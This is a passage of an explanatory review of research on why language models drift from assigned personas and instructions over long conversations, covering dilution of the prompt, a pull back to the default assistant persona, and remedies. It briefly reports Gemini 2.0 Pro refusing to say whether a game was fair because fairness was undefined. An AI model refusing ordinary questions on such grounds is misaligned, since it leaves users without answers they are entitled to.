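Yan and colleagues tested the objection by telling models that the problem contained no errors and that they should follow its literal meaning. If models had mainly been correcting supposed typos, the instruction should have closed most of the gap. Scores on the altered text problems rose by only about 5 points on average, after a drop of 52. o1 gained more (30% to 41%) than DeepSeek-R1 (23% to 26%).

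The instruction also lowered Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the original problems from 82% to 44%, in part because the model became too literal. When asked whether a game was fair, it refused to answer because the problem did not define fairness.

Other prompts had similarly limited effects. Three versions of a hint that the problem had no typos raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy on the altered AIME problems from 30% to between 36% and 43%. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues told models not to use memorized solutions or assume a standard interpretation, which raised the scores of the five open models by 5 to 10 points.

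A defender of the objection could reply that the models did not believe these assurances. In one of Jang and colleagues' examples, the prompt included an explicit statement that the puzzle was not a Tower of Hanoi problem, and the model treated that as a typo too. But nobody types such a sentence by accident, so a reading that dismisses it is no longer charitable to the user, whatever its cause.

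The comparison with people, who usually took the plain riddles at face value, is weaker evidence against the objection than it seems. The participants solved only about half of the real riddles, and Fascendini and colleagues excluded answers from people who already knew the riddle. Someone who has never heard the original has no reason to suspect a typo and no old answer to return to. A fairer comparison would use people who know the riddles by heart.

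Charitable reading also fits the odds account. If users often mistype famous puzzles, the familiar version should have high prior odds, and a single changed word may not outweigh them. More evidence for the change should then help, as it did when the boat was both floating and drifting.

It also helped on 32 of Yan and colleagues' altered problems that have no solution, where no model scored above 15% without help. GPT-4.5 got 13% of these right. Its score rose to 31% when it was told that the problem contained no errors, and to 58% when it was also shown an example of another unsolvable problem. The same additions raised DeepSeek-R1's score only from 3% to 11%, so the amount of evidence needed to overcome a default differs greatly between models.

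## The case for a pull: assigned characters that fade into the default assistant

The typing-error objection is weak when someone gives a model a character to play, because people don't write character descriptions by accident. The default is also different, since it is mainly the assistant persona. If that persona exerts a pull, the model's replies should increasingly resemble those of a baseline run, even though the character's description is still in the context.

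### Eight characters over a hundred rounds

In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2026) tested this on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and six open models with 4 to 49 billion parameters. The models played eight fictional characters, including Gaston from *Beauty and the Beast*, the vampire Lestat and HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The system prompt, a block of instructions that stays in front of the conversation, contained a description of the character and an instruction never to reveal that the model was an AI.

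Each model had two kinds of long conversation in every role. In one, an interviewer asked the character about its childhood, its work and its favorite food. The other consisted of requests that real people had sent to chatbots, such as a recipe for shortbread or a five-day plan for Vienna. Both ran to 102 rounds, longer than almost any conversation people have with a chatbot. The models wrote all the replies themselves. For a baseline, they also had both kinds of conversation without a character. Every conversation fit within the model's context window, so the character description was never cut off.

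Comparing a model's early and late replies within such a conversation is unreliable, because they answer different questions. Luz de Araujo and colleagues therefore used a method they call dialogue conditioning. They cut each finished conversation at ten points, from no rounds to the full 102, and appended a test question to each piece. The model answered, and the researchers discarded the answer before asking the next question. Because the same question came after 0, 11, 22 rounds and so on, changes in the answer must come from the preceding conversation. The method also takes little compute, since each conversation can be reused for hundreds of questions.

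The questions covered the character's life, its personality, general tasks, tasks with strict format rules, and harmful or harmless requests. A program checked the format rules, and another language model scored everything else. That model also rated the replies in the conversations themselves for knowledge, style and staying in character. These are the fidelity ratings in the first row of the table.

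| Measure | Interview about the character | Everyday requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fidelity of replies | Significantly lower only in the final rounds | Lower from round 7 onward |
| Personality scores | Closer to the baseline | Closer still to the baseline |
| Answers about the character | Worse | Worse, to a similar degree |
| General tasks | Better, approaching the baseline | Better at first, then worse |
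| Tasks with format rules | No clear trend | Gradual decline |
| Refusal of harmful requests | More frequent | More frequent |
| Refusal of harmless requests | More frequent | Less frequent |

The personality scores come from interview questions about five broad traits, such as extraversion and agreeableness. As conversations grew longer, the models' scores moved away from the character's known profile and toward the profile of the same model without a character.

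A character's fading can be visible in how the model responds to harmful requests. When Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, played Lestat with no preceding conversation, it answered a question about how to kill someone painfully by describing pressure points. After the full interview, it refused to answer. When asked what kind of drug crack is, also after the interview, it described itself as "a safe and helpful AI assistant", although the vampire instructions were still in the system prompt.

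### How much of the fading is a return

Luz de Araujo and colleagues conclude that the models revert to their no-persona behavior rather than becoming erratic. Personality scores and an analysis of wording both support this. For the wording analysis, a program searched for sets of words that distinguished each character's replies from the baseline's before any conversation had taken place. "Magnificent" was typical of Gaston, and "As an AI" of the baseline. Over the conversations, the character's patterns became rarer and the baseline's more common. After the full conversation, the program found 41% fewer patterns that distinguished the two, so the characters had faded considerably but not completely.

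The results on instructions are weaker evidence. Models did worse on these tasks when they played a character, and the gap to the baseline narrowed in long conversations. But in the conversations made up of everyday requests, the gap on format rules narrowed because the baseline got worse, which may only show that a hundred rounds of unrelated requests make any model less careful. Quality on the general tasks also fell in the later rounds, with and without a character. On those tasks, the scoring model agreed with a human rater hardly more often than chance would predict, with a kappa of 0.12 compared with 0.96 for refusals (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

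On one measure, the characters moved away from the baseline. They refused harmless requests more often than the baseline from the start, and in the interviews they came to refuse even more. Some of these refusals were in character, and counting refusals doesn't distinguish those from an assistant's caution. For example, after 102 rounds as Juno MacGuff, a sarcastic teenager, Gemini would not give out Minnie Mouse's home address because Juno was not "some Disney character's personal assistant". The baseline answered that Minnie lives in Toontown.

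The contrast between the two kinds of conversation is harder to interpret. Fidelity declined earlier and further with everyday requests than in the interviews, even when the researchers compared conversations with the same number of tokens, so the amount of text cannot be the whole explanation. In terms of the odds described earlier, a request for shortbread is typical of what assistants receive, so each such request is evidence for the default, whereas an interviewer who addresses Gaston by name keeps supplying evidence for Gaston. Lu and colleagues similarly found that models without an assigned character stay close to the assistant persona in conversations about coding and writing. A few of the everyday requests, such as "Who made you?" and "What data can you access?", even invited the model to drop the role.

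The interviews are the better test of a pull because their questions do not favor the assistant. Characters lasted longer in interviews but still faded. Answers to questions about the character's life got significantly worse after both kinds of conversation, with no significant difference between the two. An ideal predictor that began firmly in character and received only neutral questions should on average stay in character, so this decline needs further explanation.

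Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that as the conversation grows, it dilutes the effect of the character description, which is then less able to compete with the model's strong priors. This explanation combines dilution with a pull, and their experiment cannot separate the two because each round adds both distance from the description and text that the model wrote. Comparing model sizes does not separate them either. Larger models kept their characters better, though the characters faded significantly even in the largest. With memorized text, larger models were sometimes more likely to return to the default.

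### An agent that stopped being Paul

In February 2026, a user sent an ordinary greeting to Paul, an always-on personal agent. The agent replied as if Paul were someone else and denied that it could send messages on Discord, the chat service they were using. Fraile Navarro (2026) traced the cause and built an experiment from it in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*

Paul ran on Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model. Between conversations, a timer sent the agent messages called heartbeats, prompting it to check whether anything needed attention. Fraile Navarro first suspected that a long series of heartbeats had gradually displaced the character. But as long as the persona's description stayed in the system prompt, none of 46 tests reproduced the failure, not even an exact replay of the original conversation.

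The fault was in the harness, the software that ran the agent. It put Paul's description into the system prompt when a session began but left it out whenever the session resumed. In one logged test session, the system prompt shrank from 44,654 characters on the first turn to 27,478 on the second. The model still had the harness's general instructions and all the earlier messages, including those it had written as Paul, but no longer had the instructions to be Paul.

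In the main experiment, each session had 1, 3, 7 or 15 heartbeats before the user's greeting. Paul's description appeared either on every turn or only on the first. A session failed if the agent answered the user with the code meant for heartbeats, did not recognize that it was talking to the user on Discord, or treated Paul as someone else.

| Persona description | Heartbeats | Any failure | Treated Paul as someone else |
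| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On every turn | 1 to 15 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| First turn only | 1 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| First turn only | 3 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| First turn only | 7 | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| First turn only | 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Without the description, 37 of 40 sessions failed, and more heartbeats did not make failure more likely. All ten sessions with a single heartbeat failed, so the rate could not rise further, and there could still be a gradual effect that is complete after one heartbeat. But the results are evidence against the character wearing away slowly. Repetition did change how the agent failed. Half of the sessions produced only the heartbeat code after one heartbeat, but none did after 15, when the agent instead explained at more length that the message was for Paul.

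The character sometimes persisted after the description was lost. When the heartbeats were replaced with a human conversation full of details about Paul, the agent did not treat Paul as someone else in any of 20 sessions. Heartbeats are both automatic and impersonal, so this comparison can't show which difference mattered. The result fits the odds account, in which recent text in Paul's voice can substitute for the missing instruction.

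Restoring the description just before the greeting prevented the failure in all 10 sessions. In five further sessions, Fraile Navarro removed the description for one turn and restored it for the next. Each time, the agent went from speaking about Paul to speaking as Paul.

These results come from a single model in a single harness, and they differ from the fading of Gaston and Lestat in an important way, because most of the premise was gone. Every view predicts that a model will return to its default once someone deletes the instruction to be Paul, whether or not there is a pull. The harness's own system prompt was also still in the context, and it supported the default. Fraile Navarro found no return while the description stayed in place, but 15 short exchanges are a far milder test than 102 rounds, and openly denying one's name is a much cruder sign of fading than a change of style.

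### Represented and enacted personas

The experiment is more informative about the effect of a persona in the context. In the original incident, the user objected ("I'm reading you on Discord, mate") and the agent went back to chatting normally. Fraile Navarro sent the same objection to the 37 failed sessions, and 13 recovered the same way. In one of the others, the agent classified the objection as part of a conversation between the user and Paul and ignored it.

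Fraile Navarro ran more sessions to check whether the recovered agents were Paul again, as they seemed to be. When asked "who am I talking to right now?" after recovering, only 1 of 18 answered as Paul, compared with all 17 agents that had kept the description throughout. These counts use a scoring rule that Fraile Navarro revised after the scorers disagreed about answers that mentioned both names. The original rule gave similar counts, 0 of 18 and 15 of 17.

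Fraile Navarro draws a distinction from these results between representing a persona and enacting it. A persona is represented when information about it is available to the model, and enacted when the model speaks as that persona, so that "I" refers to Paul. The ambiguous answers illustrate the difference. An agent with the description might call itself Paul and add that it was "Opus 4.5 under the hood", while an agent without it might call itself Claude and add that "Paul" was the name of the bot, though both have the same information. The conversation history was enough to keep Paul represented but usually not enough to keep Paul enacted.

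A return to the default can therefore go unnoticed. In another test, the user's greeting did not mention Paul by name. The ten agents without the description gave replies that looked normal, and none denied being Paul, but when asked directly, all ten said they were Claude. This also weakens the encouraging result after the detailed conversation, because counting open denials would miss agents that had stopped being Paul without saying so.

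In *LLM-Based Educational Simulation*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap while the persona prompt stayed in the context. Five models played students with different levels of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and talked with a friend about their school day. After every three exchanges, the model filled in a symptom questionnaire about itself, and three other models rated the symptoms visible in the conversation, both on scales from 0 to 36. For students with strong symptoms, the self-reports changed by 0.1 points between the first check and the last, while the observers' ratings fell by 4.0.

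The observers' ratings may have fallen because the model gradually stopped enacting a character it still represented, or because the conversation moved to topics that gave the student less occasion to mention losing homework. When the researchers replaced the friend with fixed questions about lectures, group work and homework, the ratings fell by only 0.1 points, 97% less than with the friend. This result fits both explanations, since the questions could have kept the character active or just kept prompting it to mention its symptoms.

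Self-reports are also a doubtful measure of what the model represents. In a separate experiment, models told only that they were students reported about as many symptoms as models told to play a student with moderate ADHD (18.2 and 18.0 points). But when observers rated the models' accounts of their day, they saw far fewer symptoms in the plain students (4.4 points) than in the students with ADHD (16.6). The questionnaire evidently draws out symptoms that the model would not otherwise show.

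### Remedies that need no retraining

If a character fades because the model loses track of its role, a clearer record of the conversation might help. In *SPASM*, Luo and Laban (2026) had pairs of models talk to each other, one playing a client with a persona and the other responding to the client. Before each reply, their method relabels every earlier message as either the next speaker's own or its partner's. In conversations of up to 20 messages, this modestly reduced the drift in what clients said about their worries and emotions.

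The relabeling had a much larger effect on echoing, in which a model slips into its partner's role. Human raters found echoing in 9% to 82% of conversations with an ordinary history, depending on the pair of models, and in none with relabeling. When a model playing a client begins to talk like an adviser, it looks much like a model returning to its assistant persona, so some apparent returns in conversations between two models may be confusion about which role belongs to which model.

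Reminders are the more common remedy, but a reminder can work without showing why the persona had weakened. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied the opposite problem, in which models lose their usual assistant manner during long coding sessions. Inserting an exchange of about 78 tokens restored that manner in nearly all the models they measured, but it also raised the scores of models that had barely drifted. On a set of strict format rules, an exchange with the same structure but nothing about a persona worked just as well. Ding and colleagues conclude that the exchange acts as a general reset. Part of the exchange also nearly dictates the answers, since it tells the model that it has no aesthetic preferences before a question about its favorite programming language.

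Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) compared different reminders in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open models played students with strong or moderate ADHD in 1,200 conversations with a friend. The student replied 14 times in each conversation, and after every two replies, four models rated the visible symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54.

The researchers varied both the content and the timing of the reminders. A short reminder told the model to remember the persona in its system prompt, while a full one repeated the whole description. Some conversations had three reminders at fixed points, and others had one whenever the score had moved about 4.3 points from its first value. A further group received specific instructions instead, written by a separate model that compared the latest ratings with the first ones and described in a few sentences which symptoms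 the student should show more or less. The last column of the table covers the period after the second rating, when reminders could begin to have an effect.

| Reminder | Timing | First score | Last score | Reduction in rate of decline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Short | Fixed | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Short | When the score moved | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full description | Fixed | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
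| Full description | When the score moved | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific instructions | When the score moved | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

Every kind of reminder slowed the decline, but none stopped it. Reminders triggered by signs of drift worked no better overall than those on a fixed schedule, even though there were more of them, typically four or five per conversation instead of three. Across all the conversations, repeating the full description worked somewhat better than the short reminder, but the difference was not significant for strong or moderate symptoms alone.

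The modest effect of repeating the full description is compatible with dilution. Each reminder put the premise right next to a reply, but it stayed in the context for only that reply, and every rating covered two. Scores held roughly steady across the intervals with a reminder and fell by about five points across those without one, as expected if the description works when it is close and loses its influence soon afterward.

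Specific instructions did far better, and most of the fall in that group came before the first instruction could take effect. Leins and colleagues suggest that a fading persona may be partly a failure to apply the description to a particular situation, which would fit the gap between represented and enacted personas. However, the comparison is biased toward these instructions because the model that wrote them was given scores on the same 18 symptoms that determined the result, so it could tell the student exactly which symptoms the raters were missing. The study also had no group without a persona, so the falling scores show that the students' symptoms became less visible, but not that the models were returning to their default way of talking.

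## The case for dilution: the premise loses its influence as text accumulates

A character can fade even if nothing pulls the model back toward its assistant persona. The character's description stays the same length while the conversation grows, so it makes up less and less of the text that determines the next word. If this is the explanation, any instruction should fade in the same way, whatever the model's default is.

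### Drift within eight rounds

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, proposed this explanation after one of the first measurements of persona drift. They had two copies of Llama 2 70B, a chat model Meta released in 2023, talk to each other for eight rounds with different system prompts. One copy might be told "Always reply in French" and the other to be very happy. They then returned to each round, replaced the partner's message with a test question, such as what to do in London as a tourist, and had the model answer again. A short program scored the answer, for example by estimating how likely it was to be in French.

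Across 200 conversations, the models followed their own prompts less and less as each conversation went on. GPT-3.5 did better, but its score still dropped by 10%. Llama also gradually began to follow its partner's prompt. A pull back to the usual assistant manner doesn't easily explain why a model would start acting very happy because its partner was told to. The change makes more sense if the model's own instruction was losing influence to the rest of the context.

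Li and colleagues looked for the cause in the model's attention heads. In each head, the current token gives every token in the context a score s, and a function called softmax turns the scores into weights:

aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ)

The head then combines information from all the tokens in proportion to their weights. The weights add up to 1, so each new token takes some weight away from the others. In a smaller Llama 2 model, the combined weight of the system prompt's tokens fell considerably over the conversation. Further training on human feedback gave the prompt more weight but did not stop the decline.

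Their remedy, split-softmax, restores some of the system prompt's weight. If the system prompt has a combined weight of π, the method replaces it with πᵏ, where k is between 0 and 1, and scales down the other weights so that the total is still 1. With k at 0.5, a weight of 4% becomes 20%. The method requires access to the model's internals but no retraining. Stronger versions lowered Llama's score on a test of general knowledge.

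Li and colleagues compared split-softmax with two other remedies when each lowered test scores by the same amount, and split-softmax kept models to their instructions as well or better. One, repeating the system prompt before the partner's messages, worked better late in the conversation but used a lot of context. The other, classifier-free guidance, exaggerates the system prompt's effect much as context extrapolation does. It worked remarkably well in the first round but much less well later, which fits dilution because the prompt had less influence left to exaggerate by then.

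### The dilution law

The simplest version of the idea assumes that a head gives every token the same score. If the premise has P tokens and t further tokens follow it, each token has a weight of 1/(P + t), and the premise as a whole has

share = P / (P + t)

A 30-token premise makes up half of the text after 30 further tokens, 10% after 270, and 3% after 970. From then on, its share roughly halves each time the text doubles in length.

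The law also implies that longer premises last longer. The agent Paul kept its persona for as long as its description stayed in the system prompt. That description was about 17,000 characters long, or perhaps 4,000 tokens, so fifteen short exchanges would hardly have reduced its share of the context.

Real attention heads weight some tokens more than others, and Li and colleagues' measurements do not follow this law. If a model wrote a 300-token reply after a 30-token prompt and 300 tokens of conversation, uniform attention would lower the prompt's share from 9% to 5% over the course of the reply. In the attention head that Li and colleagues plotted, the prompt's share stayed almost constant within each reply and dropped sharply between replies. They suggest that the model's own words stay close to the prompt in its internal representation, while the partner's words introduce something new.

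If they are right, text from other people dilutes a premise but the model's own text does not. Later evidence suggests otherwise, at least for small models.

### Two prompts, one continuation

Attention weights are only an indirect measure of influence, because a token can receive a lot of weight and contribute little information. Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, measured the influence itself. (The title refers to the idea in physics that a black hole keeps almost no trace of the matter that formed it.)

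The experiment starts with two prompts, which may differ in a single word, paraphrase each other, say the same thing in English and French, or be unrelated. Xiang put the same Wikipedia passage after both and ran the model on each version. Because the model processes this fixed passage instead of generating its own text, a method called teacher forcing, any remaining difference between the two runs must come from the prompts.

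At each point in the passage, the model has a hidden state, a long list of numbers that each layer of the network updates. Xiang subtracted one run's hidden state from the other's and called the result the prompt offset. He then took the part of the offset common to eight passages and compared its size with the variation between passages. That variation stayed nearly constant in the trained models, so a shrinking offset means the prompt is becoming harder to detect.

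The offset shrank approximately as a power of the number of tokens since the prompt:

offset ∝ t^(−α)

If α were 1, the offset would shrink as fast as the premise's share of attention does when attention is uniform. A smaller α means slower decay. The offset halves each time the text grows by a factor of 2^(1/α), which is about 3.2 when α is 0.6. An offset measured at token 100 would then halve by token 317 and halve again by about token 1,000. Each halving takes more tokens than the last, so the offset has no fixed half-life.

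Xiang measured α in small open models, including untrained versions with random weights. The last column of the table shows how much the text must grow to halve the offset, calculated from α in the last layer.

| Model | α, first layer | α, third layer | α, last layer | Growth that halves the offset |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia 160M, untrained | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 6.9-fold |
| Pythia 160M, trained | 0.97 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 2.9-fold |
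| Pythia 1B, untrained | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 8.2-fold |
| Pythia 1B, trained | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 3.3-fold |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, untrained | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 47-fold |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, trained | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 3.3-fold |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, trained | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 3.5-fold |

Beyond the first layers, α was mostly between 0.55 and 0.7 in trained models. Training made the prompt's influence fade faster, although one might expect training to help a model keep track of its prompt.

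The size of the difference between the prompts hardly affected how fast the offset decayed. In the last layer of the trained Pythia 160M, α was 0.70 when the prompts were two unrelated sentences and 0.69 when they differed by one word, although the unrelated sentences produced a larger initial offset. In a preliminary run, text the model had written itself gave nearly the same α as human text, which counts against the idea that only other people's words dilute a premise.

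These results are less worrying for users than they may seem. The prompts were ordinary sentences unrelated to the passages, such as a remark about rain in Paris, and a good predictor should stop using an irrelevant sentence. Xiang also found that the deep layers of trained models lost the prompt's influence more slowly when the passage's sentences were in random order, perhaps because recent text is less useful for prediction when it is shuffled. Some of the fading may therefore reflect what the model has learned about relevance. All the models in the table were only pretrained, so a model trained on dialogue might stay influenced by a system prompt for longer.

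### Direct and relayed influence

A prompt can affect a later token directly, when that token attends to the prompt, or indirectly, when it attends to an intermediate token that has already picked up information from the prompt. Xiang calls the second route relay. The intermediate tokens are the same in both runs, but their hidden states differ beyond the first layer, and this difference can pass from token to token.

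In the first layer there is almost no relay, because the intermediate tokens do not yet carry information from the prompt. In the deeper layers of the untrained Pythia 160M, relay accounted for 73% to 97% of the squared offset late in the text, and in the deepest layers the relayed part hardly decayed. This is why untrained networks keep a trace of the prompt for so long.

Training weakened relay early, between steps 128 and 512 of 143,000, when the relayed part began to fade and α rose from 0.41 to 0.68 in the last layer. By the end of training, relay produced about half of the late offset in the deeper layers, and the direct and relayed parts partly cancelled each other. The decay rate of the total therefore no longer followed simply from the rates of the two parts.

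### A bound that is too loose to use

Xiang also proved an upper limit on the offset. For a network with L layers and prompts of at most P tokens,

offset(t) ≤ C · P · (L + ln t)^(L−1) / t

where C is a constant that depends on the network's weights. The division by t comes from dilution, since the prompt occupies a fixed number of positions in a growing text. The logarithm comes from relay, which can add one logarithmic factor for each layer after the first. In a simplified network with uniform attention, the offset decays in exactly this way, so no proof could remove the logarithms in general.

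The limit approaches zero as the text gets longer, so two different prompts followed by the same text would eventually lead to the same prediction for the next token. The prompts could still matter overall, however, because small effects on many successive tokens could add up.

At the lengths that Xiang measured, the limit is too high to be useful. C contains a factor of e^Δ, where Δ is the gap between the highest and lowest attention scores for a given token. In the early layers of the trained Pythia 160M, the typical gap is 17 to 18, which makes this factor more than 10 million. For a 30-token prompt, the limit would become informative only after far more than 300 million tokens, but the model can take in only 2,048.

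Even without C and P, the logarithms make the expression for 12 layers fall only about sevenfold between the first token and the thousandth, whereas 1/t falls a thousandfold. The theorem therefore neither predicts nor contradicts the measured values of α. The proof also does not cover some designs, such as sliding-window attention, in which a token can attend only to a fixed number of recent tokens.

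### Giving the prompt more attention

If dilution causes the decay, cancelling it should stop the decay. Xiang tested this by adding a bonus to the attention scores of the prompt's tokens:

bonus = s · ln(tokens so far / P)

Here s sets the strength of the bonus. If attention were otherwise uniform, a 30-token prompt in a 1,000-token text would get 3% of the attention without the bonus, about 15% with s at 0.5 and about half with s at 1. As a placebo, Xiang gave the same bonus to an equally long stretch at the start of the passage instead of the prompt.

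| Strength s | α, bonus on prompt | Rise in perplexity | α, placebo | Rise in perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.65 | – | 0.65 | – |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 2.6% | 0.63 | 1.3% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 16.1% | 0.53 | 10.3% |

The figures are for the last layer of the trained Pythia 160M. The full bonus removed most of the decay. A version tuned separately for each attention head removed all of it, but raised perplexity by at least 140%, so the model became much worse at predicting text. The placebo also slowed the decay a little, probably because the first words of the passage already carried information from the prompt.

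Xiang concludes that dilution is necessary for the decay in these networks. The placebo makes it unlikely that the bonus worked merely by disrupting the model. But extra attention to a prompt would strengthen its influence regardless of what had weakened it. The best evidence that dilution is enough by itself to cause the decay therefore comes from the untrained networks, which have nearly uniform attention and no learned defaults to return to.

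The bonus also helped models follow instructions. Xiang told the chat version of Qwen2.5 0.5B to answer only in French and had it write 2,048 tokens. The proportion of answers entirely in French rose from 31% to 94% with s at 0.5. With the 1.5B model, it rose from 84% to between 94% and 100%. The bonus also made the 1.5B model write about the instruction itself more often. This happened in the second half of 19% of its texts without the bonus and 56% to 69% with it, partly because the model had to keep writing after its story had ended.

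In 78% of eight-turn conversations with an English-speaking user, the 1.5B model stayed in French throughout. Bonuses of two strengths raised this to 84% and 91%. A constant bonus of the same average size did about as well (84% and 88%), although the dilution law implies the correction should grow with the text. With only 32 conversations in each group, these differences could be due to chance.

### Poems under a different prompt

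Hidden states affect users only through the words the model writes. In *Production and Perception in LLMs*, Marklová, Milička and colleagues (2026) measured how a prompt's influence on those words changes as the text grows. They had Llama 3.1 8B write the first 100 tokens of a poem about each of 1,089 animals and pairs of animals, using the prompt "Please write a poem about [animal]", and recorded each token's probability. They then recorded the probabilities of the same tokens after a prompt asking the model to rate the poem and, as a control, after a reworded request to write one.

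The change from writing to rating shifted the probability of a token by 3.4 percentage points on average, and the rewording shifted it by 1.0. Both effects were largest at the start of the poem. For the change to rating, the researchers fitted the curve

difference = 0.0427 · e^(−0.0083x) + 0.0016

where x is the token's position in the poem. In an exponential curve like this one, the part that decays has a fixed half-life, here ln 2 / 0.0083, or about 84 tokens. The confidence interval for the decay rate corresponds to half-lives between 38 and 98 tokens.

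That half-life is almost as long as the range of text used for the fit, which covers only positions 10 to 100. When Marklová and colleagues ran a larger experiment that included the same pair of prompts, the fitted rate was 0.021, a half-life of 33 tokens, and the curve levelled off at 0.018 instead of 0.0016. Across all twelve combinations of a writing prompt and a rating prompt, the half-lives ranged from about 12 to 77 tokens, and the researchers call the fitted parameters "relatively chaotic".

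The choice of curve matters a lot for longer texts. The table sets the influence at token 100 to 100% and extends three curves from there. The exponential curve omits the small constant at the end of the formula.

| Tokens after the prompt | Uniform attention, 30-token premise | Power law, α = 0.6 | Exponential, half-life of 84 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 200 | 57% | 66% | 44% |
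| 400 | 30% | 44% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 13% | 25% | 0.06% |

The curves describe different quantities (attention, hidden states and word probabilities), so they need not agree. But the exponential curve is probably a poor guide beyond the range of the data. It implies that an instruction loses more than 99.9% of its influence after 1,000 tokens, which would make it useless in ordinary conversations, and system prompts work for longer than that.

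Marklová and colleagues repeated the experiment with four more models. In two of the five, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B, the effect of the change to rating did not shrink to the size of the rewording's effect. Both models had gone through post-training, but so had Mistral 7B, where the two effects did converge, as they did for Llama.

There is also a harmless reason for the prompt to matter less as a poem goes on. After fifty tokens, the poem itself makes clear that it is about a hedgehog, so the prompt adds little. Even a predictor that used every token perfectly would rely on the prompt less and less. A better test of dilution would use a premise that still matters after many turns and check whether the model still follows it.

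### Constraints over fifty turns

Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) provide such a test in *SEQUOR*, with conversations far longer than Li and colleagues' eight rounds. They asked eleven models to follow constraints that real users had given chatbots, such as "Don't use any pronouns", while answering 50 everyday questions. They kept only constraints that small models broke in at least 70% of their answers when not told to follow them, so breaking a constraint usually means doing what a model would do by default.

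With a single constraint, average accuracy fell by 26% between the first turn and the last. For the best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, it fell by up to 12%. With three constraints from the start, the average drop was 38%, and when the user added them one at a time, it was 63%. Where the constraint was to avoid pronouns, each answer without them was another example of following it, so the model's own text should have helped to preserve the constraint.

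In some conversations, a new constraint replaced the old one every five or ten turns. Each time, accuracy returned to its first-turn level and then often fell faster than it had at the start. The recovery suggests that accuracy was affected by how recently the user had stated the constraint, and that the models had not become worse at following constraints in general.

But the simple dilution law predicts that a constraint added late in a conversation should be weak from the start and then hardly fade. After ten turns of 300 tokens each, a new 30-token constraint would start with a share of only 1% and still have 0.7% five turns later. The results make more sense if models give extra weight to recent text, so that a new instruction starts strong and quickly loses its advantage.

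However, restating the premise recently is not always enough to maintain its influence. When Leins and colleagues repeated a simulated student's full description five times in a conversation instead of three, the student's symptoms faded almost as fast.

*Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026) reports that models broke the constraints in their instructions during six-turn conversations, even though the text never filled more than 6.3% of the context window. It concludes that forgetting cannot explain this. That is right if forgetting means that the instructions no longer fit in the window, but it does not rule out dilution, which depends on the amount of text rather than the room left. In a window of 200,000 tokens, 6.3% is 12,600 tokens, and instructions of 300 tokens would make up about 2% of them. A stronger objection to dilution is that different models responded differently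 to identical prompts, which the amount of text alone cannot explain.

### Where the text goes next

Dilution can explain why a premise loses its influence, but not what replaces it. Once that influence is gone, the next token depends on the model's weights and the rest of the text. If that text already fits the premise, the model can keep writing as if the premise held.

In another experiment, Xiang let the models write freely after different prompts and tested whether a simple classifier could identify the prompt from the words in a short stretch of the output. After 512 tokens, the classifier could no longer detect a changed detail, a paraphrase or a change of genre. It could still identify the prompt's language with 81% accuracy for Qwen2.5 0.5B and 84% for Pythia 160M, compared with 50% for guessing.

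Under teacher forcing, the offset between an English prompt and its French translation decayed about as fast as the offset from a one-word change, so the models had no special memory for language. In free generation, the prompt determines the language of the first few words, and those words determine the language of the next, so the text preserves the premise after the prompt's influence has faded.

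Even so, between 4 and 11 of every 32 Qwen runs switched languages, depending on the scene in the prompt. Most of the switches were to Chinese, which Xiang describes as the model's dominant mode. Dilution explains why the prompt did not prevent these switches, but to explain why most were to Chinese, we need to know how likely each kind of switch is.

Suppose that text in another language has a 1 in 1,000 chance of switching to the default language at each token, and that text in the default language has a 1 in 10,000 chance of switching away. If every run starts in the other language, 39% will be in the default language after 512 tokens and 91% in the long run. Most runs would eventually return to the default and stay there for a long time, even though no mechanism at any step resists or corrects a departure.

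Defaults also vary from model to model. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) gave models minimal prompts with no topic. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS mostly produced programming (27%) and mathematics (25%) content, Llama tended toward literary text, and Qwen often wrote multiple-choice questions. However, a long conversation in which the premise has faded differs from a nearly empty prompt because it still supplies a topic and a style.

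The default can also depend on the task. Li, Xu and Xie (2025), in *Language Drift in Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, asked chat versions of Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B questions in Chinese, Arabic or Russian and gave them reference documents in various languages. When the models left the language of the question, they mostly switched to English, even if neither the question nor the documents were in English. Xiang's smaller Qwen2.5 model had mostly switched to Chinese.

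Li, Xu and Xie, who call English an attractor, found that answers often began in the right language and changed partway through. But a review of the affected answers classified more than half of the problems as differences in how the model wrote names, so many of these cases are milder than a full change of language.

The original language can still influence a model's predictions when the model switches to another. *Language Confusion Gate* (2025) examined points where Qwen3 8B was at risk of switching because a token from another language was among the likely candidates. It reports that the wrong-language token was the most probable one at 57% of these points, but that a token in the right language was among the top three at 99% of them. Blocking the other language is therefore usually enough to prevent the switch.

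## The case for context: long conversations that carry models away from their defaults

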